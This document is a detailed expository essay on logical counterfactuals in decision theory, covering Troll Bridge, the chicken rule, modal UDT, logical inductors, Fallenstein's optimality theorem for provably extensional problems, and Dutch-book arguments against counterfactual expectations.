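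In his version of the proof, Demski supposes that the agent crosses and applies Löb's theorem under that supposition. A reader pointed out that this step is not valid in general, because Löb's theorem requires PA to prove □X → X outright. The proof as ordered above meets this requirement.

A proof-based agent can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't show that the bridge is safe. Demski therefore accepts its refusal to cross and objects only to the reason for it. The agent refuses because it is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. One would expect it to be unsure what would happen.

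The two programs have the same structure as the earlier example, where the payoff was 10, 0 or 5 depending on the action and on whether PA is consistent. As in that example, modal UDT stays if it considers crossing first and crosses if it considers staying first. The levels give the same result for an agent with the explicit chicken rule, whose choice also depends on which action it checks first.

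A commenter similarly objected that the argument depends too much on the last line of the agent's code. Demski replied that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on such a detail, and that one can adapt the troll to the agent. Fallenstein's counterexample can be read as such an adaptation. Its "troll" punishes action 1 exactly when the chicken rule would make the agent take it, and modal UDT avoids action 1 whichever action it considers first.

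### An agent that can weigh the risk

A proof-based agent can't take a calculated risk, but an agent with probabilities should be able to. Suppose the agent's probability distribution P gives probability 0 to the sentences that PA refutes, and only to those. The agent follows three rules:

1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(stay) = 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and stay if there is a tie.

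The first two rules are the counterpart of the chicken rule for an agent that uses probabilities. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge if rule 1 is the reason the agent crosses.

Let X again be the sentence that crossing leads to −10, and assume that PA proves it. Suppose the agent crosses. If P(cross) were positive, the agent would expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it would stay. It must therefore have crossed because of rule 1, so the troll blows up the bridge. PA can therefore prove □X → X from the code. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves X. The agent is certain of everything PA proves, so it stays.

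The size of the loss hardly matters to this argument. If an explosion cost only 0.000001, the agent would still refuse to cross, because it would compare a certain loss of 0.000001 with 0. An agent that weighed the risk against the gain of 10 would cross unless it was more than 99.99999% sure of an explosion. Demski thinks the agent should have some doubt about its own logic, but sees no justification for treating the worst outcome as inevitable. This version is more damaging than the first because the agent's decision is wrong as well as its reasoning.

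No real agent knows everything that PA proves. Demski argues that the agent only needs to find the Löbian proof and respect the proofs it finds. A commenter objects that this leaves a gap. If □ means "provable in PA", the agent may not have seen the proof of X, and may cross because it still expects a good result. If □ means "the agent will find a proof", the ordinary version of Löb's theorem does not apply. Demski answers that Critch's bounded version of the theorem can fill the gap, but admits that this takes extra assumptions, since a limited search might miss the relevant proof.

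### Exploring agents

An agent that explores could cross the bridge occasionally and see that it holds. But Demski considers random exploration another dumb reason for crossing, and connects it to the chicken rule through a series of small changes:

- take an action if one can prove that one won't take it;
- take it if its probability is 0;
- take it if its probability is below some small ε;
- take it at random with probability ε.

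In the version for agents that explore, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses in order to explore or if PA is inconsistent. The Löbian argument still applies. If PA proves that crossing is bad on some round and the agent crosses anyway, then either the agent is exploring or its logic is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge in both cases.

An exploring agent that learns only from rewards, without logical reasoning, can also fail here because its exploratory crossings all end badly. But if it starts out expecting a high enough reward from crossing, it crosses deliberately from the first round, gets 10 and keeps crossing. Demski doesn't count the failure as a real case of Troll Bridge, because it depends on the agent's starting beliefs and is a reasonable response to what the agent has seen.

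Demski claims that an exploring agent with a logical inductor does worse. It may cross for a long time, getting 10 each time, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing. That would be a striking failure, since the agent would abandon a correct belief despite plenty of evidence for it. But Demski omits the proof, saying only that it is more complicated than in the Bayesian case.

*Passing Troll Bridge*, which responds to an earlier mention of the same claim, reaches a more qualified conclusion. It uses payoffs of 1 for crossing, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion, and finds that the result depends on the kind of inductor:

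| Inductor | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Prices jump to 1 as soon as a sentence is proved | stops crossing |
| Standard construction | appears able to stop crossing |
| Modified construction with a limit on trades | appears to keep crossing |

The Löbian argument requires that a proof of "crossing leads to an explosion" would make the agent believe it. In the standard construction, each trader's budget limits its possible losses. A trader can't lose money on shares in a proved sentence, so its budget doesn't limit how many it buys. When a proof appears, even a small trader can buy enough shares to outweigh the rest of the market.

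This also casts doubt on Garrabrant's argument that a rich trader can make some inductors settle on the 5 in the 5-and-10 problem. Once there is a proof that taking the 10 yields 10, a small trader can outbid the rich one. *Passing Troll Bridge* therefore calls the argument invalid as it stands. It also conjectures that a suitable order of proofs could make any given inductor settle on either choice.

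The modified construction limits how many shares a trader can buy or sell in a day according to the trader's wealth. A rich trader, the "enforcer", buys whenever the market's estimate for crossing falls below about 0.51. This keeps the estimate above 0.505, so the agent prefers crossing to staying. Since deliberate crossings succeed, the enforcer pays at most 51 cents for shares that nearly always end up worth a dollar. The argument assumes that news of successful crossings does not arrive much later than news of explosions. It also relies on the unproved but plausible claim that the traders on the losing side will almost never become rich enough to overpower the enforcer.

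The resulting market is not strictly a logical inductor, because some fast traders can exploit it, although the theorems in *Logical Induction* still hold for it. The same limit on trades would protect a rich trader that enforced a bad choice, such as the one in Garrabrant's argument. The post calls the construction "horribly hacky" and says a proper solution would probably not use exploration.

The modified agent can cross because it would not believe a proof that the bridge will blow up. Demski thinks any solution must allow something similar, because an agent whose expectations always follow what it can prove will refuse to cross. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes separating an agent's counterfactual expectations from its conditional ones, so that the two are equal in real situations but can differ in some hypothetical ones. The agent would learn its counterfactuals from experience,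 for example by crossing many similar bridges, and could keep expecting a payoff of 10 from crossing even if PA implied otherwise. Demski had not yet constructed such an agent.

*Musings on Exploration* doubts that Troll Bridge is a good argument against conditioning with exploration in particular, because some analogue of it plausibly applies to almost any agent. If so, Troll Bridge is little help in deciding which account is best. We also can't simply give up the chicken rule in response, since Benson-Tilsen showed that a class of simple agents needs it to guarantee optimal behaviour.

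### Short proofs and real consequences

Demski notes that Troll Bridge was originally a reply to Garrabrant's informal conjecture that, when two opposite consequences of an action can both be proved, the one with the much shorter proof is the legitimate one. In the 5-and-10 problem, reading a line of U() is enough to prove that taking the 5 yields 5. Proving that it yields 1,000,000 usually takes longer, because one must first prove that the agent does not take the 5.

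The conjecture gave only a sufficient condition, and Garrabrant deliberately left "legitimate" undefined, using it for a notion that people recognise from examples. For instance, if computers could quickly solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, then P would equal NP. This seems a legitimate consequence whether or not P = NP is true.

Eisenstat refuted the conjecture with the universe that returns 10, 0 or 5. The only result PA proves for action 1 is 0, so the conjecture implies that the agent would have got 0 by taking action 1. It also counts the inconsistency of PA as a legitimate consequence of taking that action.

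Eisenstat gives two reasons to trust intuition here, even if the example seems too strange for that. First, someone unsure what would have happened should give some probability to both 0 and 10, so it is surprising for an account to give the less plausible answer with certainty. Second, the error comes from an identifiable step in the proof, the inference backwards from the action to the search that caused it.

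*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to save the conjecture by changing the theory in which one measures the proofs. For a set of axioms S, let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from S. The "probability" of φ is then

ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ)).

S may be inconsistent, in which case every sentence has a proof, but some proofs are much longer than others. If the shortest proof of φ has 100 lines and the shortest proof of ¬φ has 9,900, then ν(φ) = 0.99.

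For Eisenstat's example, take S to be PA together with "PA is consistent" and "A() = 1". These axioms are inconsistent, but one can prove "U() = 10" in a few lines by reading the code. The known proof of "U() = 0" is longer because it has to use Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The revised conjecture therefore gives 10 a high value, as intuition suggests.

The formula also fits the observation that some impossible suppositions are easier to reason about than others. If the shortest contradiction has length N, every sentence has a value between 1/(N + 2) and (N + 1)/(N + 2). Supposing that Fermat's last theorem is false allows definite answers, with values close to 0 or 1, because its refutation is long, whereas supposing that 1 + 1 = 3 keeps every value nearer to 1/2. But the formula does not explain how mathematicians reasoned coherently in naive set theory before Russell found a short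 contradiction in it.

Eisenstat found a counterexample to a stronger version of the revised conjecture too. Let X be an arithmetical sentence with no short proof or disproof, and consider these programs:

```
U():
    if A() = a and X is true:   return 10
    if A() = a and X is false:  return 0
    if A() = b:                 return 5

A():
    if PA has a short proof of "A() = a → U() = 10":  return a
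    otherwise:                                       return b
```

The agent returns b and gets 5. What it would have got by returning a should depend on X. But if we add the axioms "A() = a" and "everything PA proves is true" to PA, we get a very short proof that U() = 10, even when X is false. Since A() = a, the search must have found a proof that a yields 10, and since everything PA proves is true, U() = 10. There should be no comparably short proof of "U() = 0", because it would amount to a short disproof of X.

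A commenter at first found the answer of 10 acceptable, then noticed that the proof again reasons backwards from the action to the mathematical facts behind it. The commenter still kept the conjecture as the best available candidate, because an account may need some backward reasoning. Suppose A() and B() are different programs that both base their actions on whether the same sentence has a proof. Inferring what B() does from "A() = a" requires inferring something about that sentence. An account that blocked every such inference would lose the connection between similar agents, which was the reason for developing UDT. Eisenstat's diagnosis identifies a bad step in two proofs but gives no rule for telling bad backward steps from necessary ones.

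*Counterfactual Induction* builds proof length into a market like a logical inductor, partly because conditional prices are cheap to manipulate when an event is very unlikely. The values it assigns are not ordinary probabilities, because the value of "φ or ψ" can be less than the sum of the values of φ and ψ even when they can't both be true. For example, four mutually exclusive events, one of which must happen, might each have a value of about 1/2. Ordinary probabilities for them would add up to 1, so if the market used those as prices, a trader could buy one share in each for a total of 1 dollar and hold shares worth about 2 dollars. The market therefore needs a more general kind of price. Demski expects proof-length counterfactuals in general to have Troll Bridge problems, because they resemble the chicken rule.

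### Whether refusing to cross is a mistake

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* defends the proof-based agent's decision not to cross. The agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent and the bridge would blow up. Demski concedes that this reasoning is not obviously pathological, but does not find it obviously sane either.

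Demski's main reply is that one shouldn't evaluate an action by first assuming that one would have to be insane to take it. For example, a chess player might see a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. The player should instead work out what the move leads to before deciding whether it is foolish.

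In the exchange that followed, Demski gave up part of this argument. If a move looks foolish for independent reasons, it can make sense to expect more foolish moves after it. The objection applies only to circular reasoning, where an agent judges a move bad because of the mistakes it expects to follow, and expects those mistakes only because the move looks bad. Demski allowed that the proof-based agent's reasoning might not be circular, since it has an independent reason not to cross, which is that it can never prove the bridge safe. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, and Demski still found its reasoning "completely wrong".

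Another commenter agrees with the agent's conditional but thinks it answers an observer's question rather than the agent's. Someone who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent, when choosing, should consider only what crossing would cause. The difference is like that between learning that someone took a $1 bill and asking what would have happened if she had. But a purely causal answer would ignore the effect of an agent's choice on its twin, so a defender of UDT can't simply adopt it.

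Demski draws a similar conclusion from the smoking lesion problem, a standard objection to EDT. There, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. EDT seems to recommend not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency corresponds to the lesion and crossing corresponds to smoking. On this view, provable implication is a form of EDT, because it adds an action to what the agent knows as if the action were an observation.

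Some defenders of modal UDT accept a conclusion that Demski finds absurd, that the agent controls whether PA is consistent. They mean this in the sense that if the agent's code implies that it will not cross and it crosses anyway, PA is inconsistent. On their view, the troll's test is unfair. Demski regards this as the crux for the proof-based version and doesn't claim to refute it directly, but objects that the agent believes in the explosion only because of a circular argument, and that agents who think this way do badly.

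What counts as a dumb reason is also disputed. One reader suggested a troll that punishes any agent for crossing despite a proof that crossing is bad. Demski answered that this would beg the question by punishing agents simply for having counterfactuals that differ from provable implications. A fair troll should use a test that defenders of the theory being tested would accept as a sign of bad reasoning.

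### What the cases can establish

Here are the main results for the three accounts. "Not worked out" means that none of the sources discussed analyses the case.

| Case | Provable implication (modal UDT) | Explicit chicken rule | Inductor conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-and-10 | takes the 10 | takes the 10 | takes the 10 except when exploring; without exploration, the result is disputed |
| Fallenstein's counterexample | takes action 2, although action 1 seems better | takes action 2 | not worked out |
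| Troll Bridge | stays if it considers crossing first; otherwise crosses | stays if it checks crossing first; otherwise crosses; Demski's probabilistic agent stays | Demski claims it eventually stays, but omits the proof; depends on the inductor |
| Garrabrant's prediction problem | not worked out | not worked out | with exploration, usually takes the 10 and misses most of the reward |

The prediction problem uses the agent's own market price for an action, so it would need a new formulation for agents without prices.

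Garrabrant's conjecture was about an intuitive notion, so a clear clash with intuition was enough to refute it. Such a clash also counts against any of the three accounts if that account is meant to capture what we mean by "what would have happened". An account that is certain of an explosion in Troll Bridge has probably missed that notion. The clash matters less if the account is offered only as a method for making decisions. Its conditionals then don't need to sound right, but the agent's failure to get the 10 is still a concern.

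Intuition is less useful for choosing the right verdict. People who agree that it is wrong to say crossing would certainly have caused an explosion can still disagree about whether it would have yielded 10, would probably have yielded 10, or has no definite result. A program that always crosses gets 10, but this doesn't settle the question, because it answers a replacement counterfactual, which is about a different agent in the same place.

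Getting the right answer in a particular case also doesn't show that an account is correct. Modal UDT crosses the bridge if it happens to consider staying before crossing. The modified inductor crosses because its designer already knew that crossing was better and gave most of the money to a trader that bets on it.

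## Whether an optimality theorem could decide

People disagree about Troll Bridge, but they should all accept a valid proof. A proof that agents using one notion of "would have" do at least as well as all others seems a strong reason to call that notion the right one. Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory partly by comparing how much utility different agents get. They concede that no theory does best in every problem, because a mind reader might give $1,000,000 only to followers of EDT. But they hope one theory matches or beats its rivals in every "fair" problem, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They don't have a formal definition of fairness.

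Fair problems can be defined for agents written in GL, and Fallenstein used this definition to prove an optimality theorem for modal UDT. The theorem has to get around the fact that every agent does badly in some fair problem.

### "Evil" problems

The LessWrong user drnickbone first described problems of this kind, which Fallenstein calls "evil". Skalse (2021) gives a simple version in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*. Let XDT be any decision theory. An agent can take either a transparent box containing 1,000 dollars or an opaque box. The organiser works out which choices XDT permits in this situation, and puts 2,000 dollars in the opaque box only if XDT does not permit taking it.

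- If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get 1,000 dollars and anyone who takes the opaque box gets 2,000.
- If XDT permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing.
- If XDT permits both, the opaque box is empty. A theory that insists on the transparent box never does worse than XDT and sometimes does better.

The organiser does not need to know anything about the person choosing. The payoff depends only on which box that person takes, so this case differs from the one in which a mind reader pays followers of EDT.

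Choosing at random does not help much if the organiser can calculate the probabilities. In drnickbone's version with ten boxes, the prize is in the box that the theory is least likely to choose, so the theory's followers win at most 10% of the time. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, turns this into a theorem about agents that are uncertain what they will do. There are n boxes, and a predictor who knows the agent's beliefs puts a reward in the first one that the agent thinks it will choose with probability at most 1/n. Such a box must exist because the probabilities add up to 1. The agent can work out which box has the reward, but by its own estimate it will choose a different one with probability at least 1 − 1/n.

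Hoang concludes that choosing the action with the highest expected reward is a property an agent has in some problems, not an algorithm it can always follow. This result does not apply to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses optimally within its framework, because that framework does not let rewards depend on the probability AIXI assigns to its own actions.

One might object that the winner in an evil problem succeeds only by thinking longer, since it first has to work out what XDT does. A commenter on Fallenstein's work proposed a weaker standard, under which an agent has to match a competitor only when it is told what the competitor does. The commenter then noticed that an organiser can defeat this standard too, by simulating an agent with the same information.

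Yudkowsky and Soares would change the comparison instead. If someone punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Fiona, their example of a functional decision theorist, Yudkowsky and Soares would compare her result with the one that Carl, who follows CDT, gets in the game "act differently from Carl". This seems reasonable, but they know of no general way to translate a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another.

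### Provably extensional problems

To define fairness in GL, Fallenstein treats a decision problem as a universe with a slot for an agent. Write a for the list of formulas that describe which action the agent takes, and P(a) for the list that describes which outcome it gets. The problem is provably extensional if

GL ⊢ (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

In words, PA proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. This always holds if the universe runs the agent without referring to what PA can prove about it, because then the agent's letters occur only outside boxes.

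A universe that pays only if PA proves that the agent takes action 1 is not extensional. One agent might take action 1 unconditionally, and another might take it only if PA is consistent. Both take action 1, but PA can prove this only about the first, so only the first is paid.

Evil problems, by contrast, are provably extensional. The evil problem for a decision theory T gives an agent the best outcome if its action differs from the one T takes in this same problem, and the second best otherwise. This definition is circular, but the fixed-point theorem guarantees that it has a solution. The formula for T's action is fixed and does not mention the agent in the slot, so the agent's letters stay outside boxes. T always gets the second-best outcome, although a program that always takes some other action gets the best.

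Suppose modal UDT has two actions and plays its own evil problem. PA proves that it gets outcome 2, so an action could provably imply outcome 1 only if PA proved that modal UDT does not take that action. As before, this cannot happen if PA is sound. Modal UDT therefore finds no proof that an action implies outcome 1, moves on to outcome 2 and takes action 1. A program that always takes action 2 does better.

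### Fallenstein's theorem

In November 2014, Fallenstein showed that for every provably extensional problem there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best available outcome if it searches for proofs in PA + φ. No single version of modal UDT does best in all of these problems. PA + φ proves ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ, so we can describe the stronger search in GL by replacing □ψ in modal UDT with □(φ → ψ).

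In an extensional problem, every agent that takes action i gets the same outcome, which we can call f(i). The simplest choice for φ is the whole table of outcomes: "a program that always takes action 1 gets f(1), a program that always takes action 2 gets f(2)", and so on. Let j* be the best outcome in the table and i* an action that leads to it. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that modal UDT takes action i*. It then does the same as the program that always takes i*, so by provable extensionality it gets the same outcome. According to φ, this is j*. PA + φ can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "action i* implies outcome j*".
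2. Modal UDT's search must therefore stop at this implication or at an earlier one.
3. Wherever the search stops, the agent takes an action that provably implies some outcome j. Since φ is true and PA is sound, the agent really gets j.
4. Outcome j cannot be better than j*, because no agent gets anything better than the best outcome in the table. It cannot be worse, because the search goes from best to worst and has not gone past j*. So the agent gets j*.

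In modal UDT's evil problem, φ includes the fact that a program that always takes action 2 gets the best outcome. Modal UDT with this axiom takes action 2 and also gets the best outcome. But adding the axiom makes it a different agent, which has its own evil problem.

Giving the agent the table of outcomes as an axiom may look like cheating. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version, suggested by a commenter, with weaker assumptions. On any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any other decision theory written in GL, provided that modal UDT's axioms are true and prove which action the other theory takes and which outcome it gets. As before, this is because modal UDT's search stops at the other theory's action and outcome if it has not already found something at least as good.

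Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that the axiom need not mention the problem. For every provably extensional problem, modal UDT gets the best outcome if it adds ¬□ⁿ⊥ to PA for a large enough n, where □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ with n boxes in front of it. The sentence ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent, ¬□□⊥ means that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, and so on. These sentences are all true, and each is stronger than the one before.

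The levels used to analyse modal UDT show why. The sentence ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true at level n and above, and false below. Any GL formula without sentence letters keeps the same truth value from some level onwards, and this is its real truth value. If n is large enough, ¬□ⁿ⊥ excludes every level where a fact about the problem has the wrong truth value, so PA + ¬□ⁿ⊥ proves the true table of outcomes. In the evil problem above, ordinary modal UDT takes action 1 at every level except level 1, so n = 2, which excludes levels 0 and 1, is enough to prove which action the problem punishes.

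This is a strong result, since one sequence of plausible axioms covers every problem in the class. It suggests that modal UDT fails in these problems because its axioms are too weak, not because it gets the consequences of its actions wrong. But n depends on the problem, and for any fixed n there is an evil problem that defeats the agent.

### Several notions pass the same test

The theorem could select one notion only if agents that use the others did worse. According to the comments on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein checked the version with an explicit chicken rule and found that the result should hold for it too. The proof shows why. With a strong enough true axiom, the agent's theory proves the correct outcome for every action. The chicken rule never fires, and its presence ensures that the theory proves no other outcome for any action. The agent then compares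 the correct outcomes and takes the best action.

Logical inductors don't fit the theorem's definitions, but inductor agents that explore also learn to choose well in repeated problems of this kind. All three accounts therefore recommend the best action in an extensional problem, given enough information about it.

An agent can pass this test without any logical counterfactuals. Benson-Tilsen noted that in an extensional universe an agent could ask what *other* programs would get. It could search for proofs about a program that always takes action 1, another that always takes action 2, and so on, and then copy the most successful one. With the axioms that modal UDT needs, this agent also gets the best outcome. Its success is not evidence that it knows what would have happened if its own code had returned something else, so modal UDT's success is not evidence that modal UDT knows this.

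Benson-Tilsen's own theorem separates agents better, because it shows that a class of simple agents must play chicken, or do something equivalent, to guarantee the best outcome. But the theorem restricts what an agent is disposed to do when it finds a certain proof, and defenders of different notions of "would have" could all build that disposition into their agents.

### Universes that predict by proof

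The notions come apart when other agents or predictors reason about the agent, and there the theorem no longer applies. Patrick LaVictoire, working with Herreshoff, showed that nothing like it can hold in general. Consider two universes, each with actions a and b and a good and a bad outcome:

- In the first universe, the outcome is good if PA proves that the agent takes a, and otherwise bad.
- In the second universe, the outcome is good if PA proves that the agent takes b, and otherwise bad.

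In either universe alone, a program that always takes the right action for that universe succeeds, but no decision theory written in GL gets the good outcome in both. At level 0, every formula that starts with a box is true. The agent refers to the universe only inside boxes, so at level 0 it takes the same action in both universes. PA can prove that the agent takes a in the first universe only if it does so at every level, including level 0. The same holds for b in the second universe, so PA can't prove both.

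The obstacle is specific to agents that learn about their universe only through proofs. A program that compared the universe's source code with a stored copy could identify its universe and return the right action, and one could prove this in PA by tracing the program's execution.

Modal UDT gets the good outcome in the first universe if it considers a before b. In the second universe, the levels give a strange result:

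| Level | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | good |
| 1 | a | bad |
| 2 and above | b | bad |

The agent takes b, the action this universe checks for, but gets the bad outcome because PA cannot prove that it takes b. A program that always takes b gets the good outcome.

The theorem can also exclude a universe that seems fair by any ordinary standard. In Fallenstein's counterexample, where the payoff of action 1 depends on what PA can prove, every agent that actually takes action 1 gets the best outcome, and every agent that takes action 2 gets the middle one. The outcome therefore depends only on the action, but PA can't prove this, so the problem is not *provably* extensional.

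Stronger consistency axioms do not reliably help and may only move the misleading world to a higher level. So the theorem does not cover a case where the agent's notion of what its actions lead to is most open to doubt.

### What "could have done better" means

There is a more basic objection to using any optimality theorem to choose between accounts of logical counterfactuals. It is that the theorem itself relies on a counterfactual. The argument has five steps:

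1. A theorem that an agent does as well as possible compares what the agent got with what it could have got.
2. The agent is a fixed program that returned one action, so a claim about what it could have got is a claim about something that did not happen.
3. Such a claim can mean that a different program in the agent's place would have got more. It can also mean that the same program would have got more by returning something else.
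4. On the first reading, the theorem concerns replacement counterfactuals, and nobody was in doubt about those.
5. On the second reading, one has to choose an account of logical counterfactuals before stating the theorem, and this is the choice that the theorem was supposed to settle.

The second step makes idealised decision-making hard to define. Soares and Fallenstein point out that defining the ideal agent as one that takes the best available action leaves it unclear which actions a deterministic algorithm "could have taken".

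Fallenstein was aware of the third and fourth steps. *Third-person counterfactuals* recounts how Kenny Easwaran, Soares and Fallenstein proved the first version of the theorem during Easwaran's two-day visit to MIRI. On the first morning they discussed which kind of counterfactual to use. They chose replacement because it seemed easier to reason about, not because they thought it was better. Fallenstein writes that the logical kind "seems to be what we really care about".

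The fifth step is clearest when one judges modal UDT by Fallenstein's third-person definition, which relies on the same provable implications as modal UDT. By that standard, modal UDT is optimal whenever every action has a definite outcome. This proves little about the definition, since any agent that maximises utility according to some set of counterfactuals, even absurd ones, is optimal when judged by them.

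The choice of standard changes the verdict in all three of the cases where modal UDT does badly:

| Problem | Judged by replacement | Judged by provable implication |
|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT's own evil problem | fails, since a program that always takes action 2 does better | optimal, since both actions lead to the second-best outcome |
| Fallenstein's counterexample | fails, since a program that always takes action 1 does better | optimal, since action 1 leads to the worst outcome |
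| LaVictoire's second universe | fails, since a program that always takes b does better | no verdict, since the result of taking a is ambiguous |

In the evil problem, the logical verdict is quite convincing. The universe contains a copy of the agent's decision procedure and punishes the agent for matching it. If the procedure had returned something else, so would the copy, and the two would still have matched. Skalse considers a similar defence of XDT. If XDT recommends the transparent box, its followers get 1,000 dollars, and if it recommended the opaque box they would get nothing, so perhaps its recommendation is right. This defence uses a logical counterfactual, because it supposes that a fixed theory had a different recommendation. Skalse finds it plausible but awkward, since someone who follows another theory and takes the opaque box does not seem to be making a mistake either. What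 is rational would then depend on which theory a person already follows.

In Fallenstein's counterexample, the logical verdict seems wrong and the replacement verdict seems right. So neither standard matches intuition in every case. Choosing the standard separately for each problem would mean using intuition to check the theorem that was supposed to replace it.

### Whether replacement is neutral ground

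A defender of the theorem might accept all this and reply that replacement counterfactuals are what the debate needs. One can run another program in the same universe and see what it gets, without relying on anyone's theory of "would have". Demski and Garrabrant observe that researchers already work this way when they describe a problem, plug in an agent, and try another if the first one fails. The people comparing decision theories can do this even though an agent inside the problem cannot.

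*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) makes such a comparison using ordinary causal models. Sjölander complains that philosophers often call one theory better than another without defining how they measure performance. Sjölander proposes measuring how much utility people would get on average if someone set their decision theory to d, for example through education, since this is what a policy-maker would want to know. By this measure, the best theory is what Sjölander calls personal decision theory, which tells each agent to maximise its own utility under hypothetical interventions on its action.

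The proof assumes that the agents' relevant beliefs are correct, including their beliefs about what each action would get them, and that a decision theory affects utility only through the action it recommends. The first assumption takes for granted a notion of "would get", which the causal model supplies. The second resembles extensionality and fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor responds to the agent's theory.

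Sjölander calculates what happens in Newcomb's problem when CDT agents take both boxes and EDT agents take one. Changing everyone's theory from EDT to CDT gains each agent the 1,000 dollars in the transparent box. It also raises by Δ the probability that the predictor expects them to take both boxes, which costs each agent Δ × 1,000,000 dollars on average. EDT therefore does better if Δ is greater than 0.001. If the predictor does not respond to the change, Δ is 0 and CDT does better. The measure is clear, but the result depends on what else would change if the agents had a different theory.

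Philosophers have long faced the same difficulty in debating whether people who take both boxes should be embarrassed that they end up poorer. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes between doing well because of one's opportunities and doing well because of one's decisions. A causal decision theorist can say that people who take one box are richer because they faced a full box. Opponents reply that the full box was not just good luck, since its contents depended on what the person facing it would decide. To say which differences in wealth are due to decisions, one needs a view about what decisions affect, and the two sides disagree about that. Wells accepts the causal theorist's reply in Newcomb's problem but argues that a similar argument from success refutes EDT in a new problem Wells constructs. If Wells is right, such arguments can work, but only where the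 agents being compared have equal opportunities.

Extensional problems come close to meeting that condition. Every program that takes action i gets f(i), so it does not matter which of them we put in the agent's place. But we have seen that all three accounts, and an agent without logical counterfactuals, can recommend the best action in such problems. The evil problem is a partial exception, because the two standards for judging an agent differ on whether it did badly. But the theorem already assumes one of those standards.

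In other problems, replacement often fails to give an action a definite result. In LaVictoire's second universe, for example, a program that always takes b gets the good outcome, while modal UDT takes b and gets the bad one. The two programs differ only in how they arrive at b. To say what an agent would have got by taking b, we have to choose one of them as the replacement, and the definition of replacement includes no rule for choosing. Someone who keeps as much of the agent's reasoning as possible may choose one program, and someone who wants the simplest code may choose the other.

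*Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* suggests that we should accept this and treat a change of program as part of what "would have" means. The same source code cannot produce two different policies. A robot reads its own code and takes action X. If it had taken action Y instead, its code would have been different, and it would have read that different code. On this view, we don't need to suppose anything contradictory, and asking about a replaced program is asking the real question.

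A commenter objects that a world where the agent has different code may also differ from ours in other ways. Suppose an agent has faced the 5-and-10 choice many times and learned to take the 10. Agents whose code makes them take the 5 even after this experience might mostly exist in worlds where this choice is rare and the other option usually pays 100. If the agent judged the action by those worlds, it would take the 5. The post's author replies that it is at least as strange to suppose that a perfect optimiser's code chose the smaller amount. Fallenstein's theorem avoids this problem because it changes only the program in the slot of the universe's code. But that again requires someone to have marked the slot, which an agent inside the universe cannot take for granted.

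## Whether betting losses or learning guarantees could decide

An optimality theorem compares an agent with other programs that could take its place. Arguments about bets and learning instead concern whether the agent's own counterfactual expectations would lose it money and whether experience would correct them.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes an agent that is only 90% sure of a tautology. The agent will accept 90 cents for a promise to pay 1 dollar if the tautology is true, and so loses 10 cents. Philosophers use such cases to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

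Demski applied this method to counterfactuals in *Dutch-Booking CDT* and revised the argument in 2020. In the revised version, "CDT" covers any theory that rates actions by counterfactual expectations, including those based on logical counterfactuals.

### A sure loss in Newcomb's problem

The agent's counterfactual expectation of utility from action a is cdt(a), and its conditional expectation is edt(a). Demski argues that if the two differ for an action the agent might take, a bookmaker can take the agent's money.

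Consider a small version of Newcomb's problem. One box contains 1 dollar, and the other contains 10 dollars if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. Suppose the agent is still 50% sure that it will take one box. A causal agent holds the contents fixed, so it values the large box at 5 dollars whatever it does:

| Action | Counterfactual expectation | Conditional expectation |
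|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 5 | 10 |
| Take both boxes | 6 | 1 |

The bookmaker makes two offers.

1. Before the decision, it sells the agent a contract for 2 dollars. If the agent takes both boxes, the contract pays 6 dollars minus whatever the boxes contain. If the agent takes one box, the contract pays nothing. The agent expects the boxes to contain 1 dollar if it takes both, so it values the contract at 0.5 × (6 − 1) = 2.50 dollars and buys it.
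2. During the decision, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for 1 dollar. The agent now uses its counterfactual expectations. If it took both boxes, it would expect them to contain 6 dollars and the contract to pay nothing. If it took one box, the contract would also pay nothing. So it sells.

The agent has paid 2 dollars, received 1 and given up the contract. It has lost 1 dollar whichever action it takes.

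For any action a, the contract pays out only if the agent does a. It pays cdt(a) − U if cdt(a) is higher than edt(a), and U − cdt(a) if it is lower. The contract is worth P(a) · |cdt(a) − edt(a)| before the decision and 0 during it, where P(a) is the probability that the agent does a. The bookmaker doesn't need to predict the action and uses only numbers the agent also knows.

*Dutch-Booking CDT* points out that the possible loss is proportional to P(a). If the agent were 1% sure that it would take one box, its two expectations for one-boxing would be $0.10 and $10, but a contract on that action would be worth less than 10 cents. A standard of rationality that allows small losses could therefore allow large disagreements between the two expectations for unlikely actions.

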